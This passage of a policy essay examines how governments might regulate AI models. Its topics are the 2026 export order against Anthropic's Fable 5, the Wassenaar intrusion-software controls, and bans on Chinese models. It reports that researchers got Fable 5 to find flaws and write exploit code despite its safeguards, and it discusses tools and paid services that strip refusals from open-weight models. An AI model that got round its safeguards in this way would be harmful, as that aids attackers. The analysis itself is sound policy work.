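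Blacklisting Chinese AI companies would achieve less than its supporters hope. Axios' source said that adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List would effectively cut off American access to their models, but the list requires a licence to supply American goods and technology to the companies on it. It doesn't stop Americans from downloading those companies' models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Listing might still frighten cautious businesses away from using the models.

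Sharma notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot. Moonshot's aim is to get paid, but a developer could use the same kind of clause to require hosts to keep filters on. Such a clause would bind only companies that are easy to identify and sue, which are also the most likely to have filters already.

Governments can also make computing companies check their customers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department ordered overseas data centres with advanced American chips to identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*). The aim is to stop Chinese companies from training models on chips they aren't allowed to buy. The order wouldn't affect someone who runs a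 finished model on a machine at home, but Hadley's proposal that inference providers check large customers would be no harder to carry out.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The most drastic action against an AI model so far was also directed at a company that ran the model for customers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

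David Sacks, giving the government's side, says that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's account that a tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, already known flaws.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

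The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without public notice or comment, and has often used them to stop American companies from selling chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

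Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners. The other, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

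Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when it lets someone use a hosted model. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if the foreigner receives the technology. A Fable 5 user only sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had long regarded cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

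The government's case was stronger on two points. Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive the technology, so a ban on foreign staff handling them fits the rules fairly well. Rozenshtein also points out that the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, a definition that might cover a model's instructions for a cyberattack. However, the letter named the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, while the Harvard essay describes it as novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

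Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. It objected that a narrow trick shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic later tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order restricted a capability that people could get elsewhere.

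During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The government thus used a compulsory order to get much of what the executive order ten days earlier had asked companies to do voluntarily.

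On 13 June, the day after the letter, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and pass them on. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard this release as a response to the American order, along with a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro and one from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised freedom from export controls. Sakana's advertising may well have been a response, but no company trains a leading model overnight, so the order can at most have influenced the date of GLM-5.2's release.

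If the Commerce Department had been equally worried about GLM-5.2, it could have done very little.

| | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On servers that Anthropic uses | On the machine of anyone who downloaded them |
| Stopping all use | One letter, the same evening | Nobody can, including Z.ai |
| Repairing a safeguard | A new filter that applies to every user | A new version, which owners of the old one can ignore |
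| Choosing who has access | An approved list of organisations | No list, because the licence admits everyone |

The order is good evidence that a government can cut off a hosted model quickly, even on doubtful legal authority. It is weak evidence about downloaded models, because every step depended on Anthropic having the only copy. American export rules also exempt published material. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on 9 June, it could have argued that the rules no longer applied, and people would have been copying the file for three days before the letter arrived.

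Chicago Policy Review expects Washington to move next to what it calls export-grade intelligence, with weaker versions of American models for less trusted countries. Netscape similarly had a weaker browser for foreign users, but a weakened hosted model would be harder to get around. Foreign Netscape users could install Fortify to get full 128-bit encryption, while foreign users of a hosted model have no file to alter. They can still switch to an open-weight model, and the Review warns that broad or unpredictable restrictions would encourage this.

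### The maker of a removal tool

Farrell McKay, who wrote Fortify, was in Australia and held no American licence that the US government could revoke. A government could still try to regulate the people who write tools for removing a model's refusals. The best evidence about how such a rule would work comes from a later control on hacking software.

In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict trade related to "intrusion software". They were thinking of companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, whose spyware governments had used against dissidents. They defined intrusion software by its function, as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data, changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The controls covered the products that generate, operate or deliver intrusion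 software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

This description also fits much defensive work. A researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous writes code that defeats a protection and makes a program follow outside instructions. When the Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its product, or to discuss one with a foreign colleague. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not put the proposal into force. That year HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

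The American government went back to the other countries and asked for changes. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and they limited the part about operating intrusion software to command and control products. The Commerce Department issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. It included a broad exception for ordinary security work, but not for sales to certain governments or to customers the seller has reason to know will break into systems without permission.

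The Wassenaar control had some effect on the companies it was meant for. In 2016, for example, Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence, which it could do because Hacking Team was a registered business that sold a product. The Wassenaar rules don't cover software that its author has made freely available to everyone.

A ban on "software that removes a model's safeguards" would repeat the mistake of 2013, because developers need such software for the tests that Hadley wants them to run before a major release. The 2017 changes suggest writing the protected activities into the rule from the start. But if the rule also exempted free public software, it would not cover the program that accounted for more than half of new altered models in early 2026.

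An American licence requirement would also miss tools made in other countries. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn with an open-source program for testing security. The program came from China and ran on a DeepSeek model, so the requirement wouldn't have affected either one.

### Rules about purpose

Britain has defined some banned AI tools by the purpose they are made for. The Crime and Policing legislation that the government introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to create, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government later added a way for approved organisations to legally test whether models can generate these images, and announced a ban on tools that make fake nudes of real people. EU lawmakers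 agreed in 2026 to add a similar prohibition to the AI Act, covering both kinds of image. The European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images.

These rules avoid most of the problems that arose in regulating intrusion software, because hardly anyone except testers has a legitimate reason to make an abuse-image generator, and the British law provides for testers. Police can also find evidence of purpose in the tool itself. Someone who has retrained an image model on abuse material has plainly adapted it to generate such images, whatever the file is called.

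Such laws also make the other points in the chain easier to regulate. Once the tool is illegal, a website that learns it is hosting a copy has a legal reason to remove it, and possession is a crime even if the owner never posts the tool. People who use private copies at home will still be hard to find. The Parliament's exception raises a separate difficulty for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filter.

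A rule based on purpose would work much less well for language models without refusals. The same altered file can help a novelist, a security researcher and a burglar, and the weights don't show which of them its maker meant to help. A court would have to rely on what the maker wrote about the file, and makers could evade the rule with careful wording, just as they can evade Hugging Face's takedowns.

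The paid removal service that opened in September 2026, which its founders say serves defenders, would be a hard case. A rule based on function would prohibit it, while a rule based on purpose would allow it if the founders' description was believable. The intrusion-software rule of 2021 offers a compromise that would let the service sell to most customers but make it responsible for customers it had reason to think were planning attacks.

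Paid services are the easiest makers of altered models to regulate, though probably not the most important. Because they take payment, they know something about their customers and could screen them. Screening would achieve more if the company runs the altered model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. If it hands over the file, an approved customer can post it online immediately. Customers who are turned away could also use a free program to remove the safeguards themselves.

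### The user

American law never stopped people from using strong encryption within the United States, but France required permission to use it for most of the 1990s. France dropped this requirement for keys of up to 128 bits in 1999. French banks could apply for permission, but a person with a copy of PGP could use it without anyone knowing. A ban on running altered models would have the same weakness, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with any company. Police would mostly find the model after arresting its owner for something else.

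Governments have had more success restricting their own use. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. In October 2026 the administration barred civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products, as Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. Sharma finds that every restriction Congress has enacted on these models works through government purchasing. She thinks a ban on downloads might not be lawful.

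Government purchasing failed to bring private customers to Clipper, but purchasing bans may be better at driving them away from a product. *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) suggests that the ban could influence the choices of software firms and cloud providers. A company that sells to both federal agencies and private customers may find it simpler to drop a model than to maintain two versions of its product.

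Congress is considering broader bans. The China FIREWALL Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced in the House on 1 October, would ban Chinese models and software built on them across the federal government. A section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese companies and extends to "derivative models", meaning models made from theirs by retraining, compressing or merging. As written, this would include thousands of the altered Qwen models on Hugging Face. Zhou notes that neither was law by mid-October.

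The House committees' report of 20 November shows why such a rule would be hard to enforce. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so checking for payments to Chinese developers would not reveal that either company uses these models.

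The House committees want companies to keep a list of the AI components in their products. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures are among the 12 recommendations in the committees' report, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). Federal contractors would mostly comply, because they could lose their contracts if they submitted a false list. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so compliance would be slow and sometimes expensive.

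The committees write that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. But the purchasing bans and the proposals to widen them all depend on where a model comes from. A contractor that replaced an unaltered Qwen with a copy of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed would satisfy all of them.
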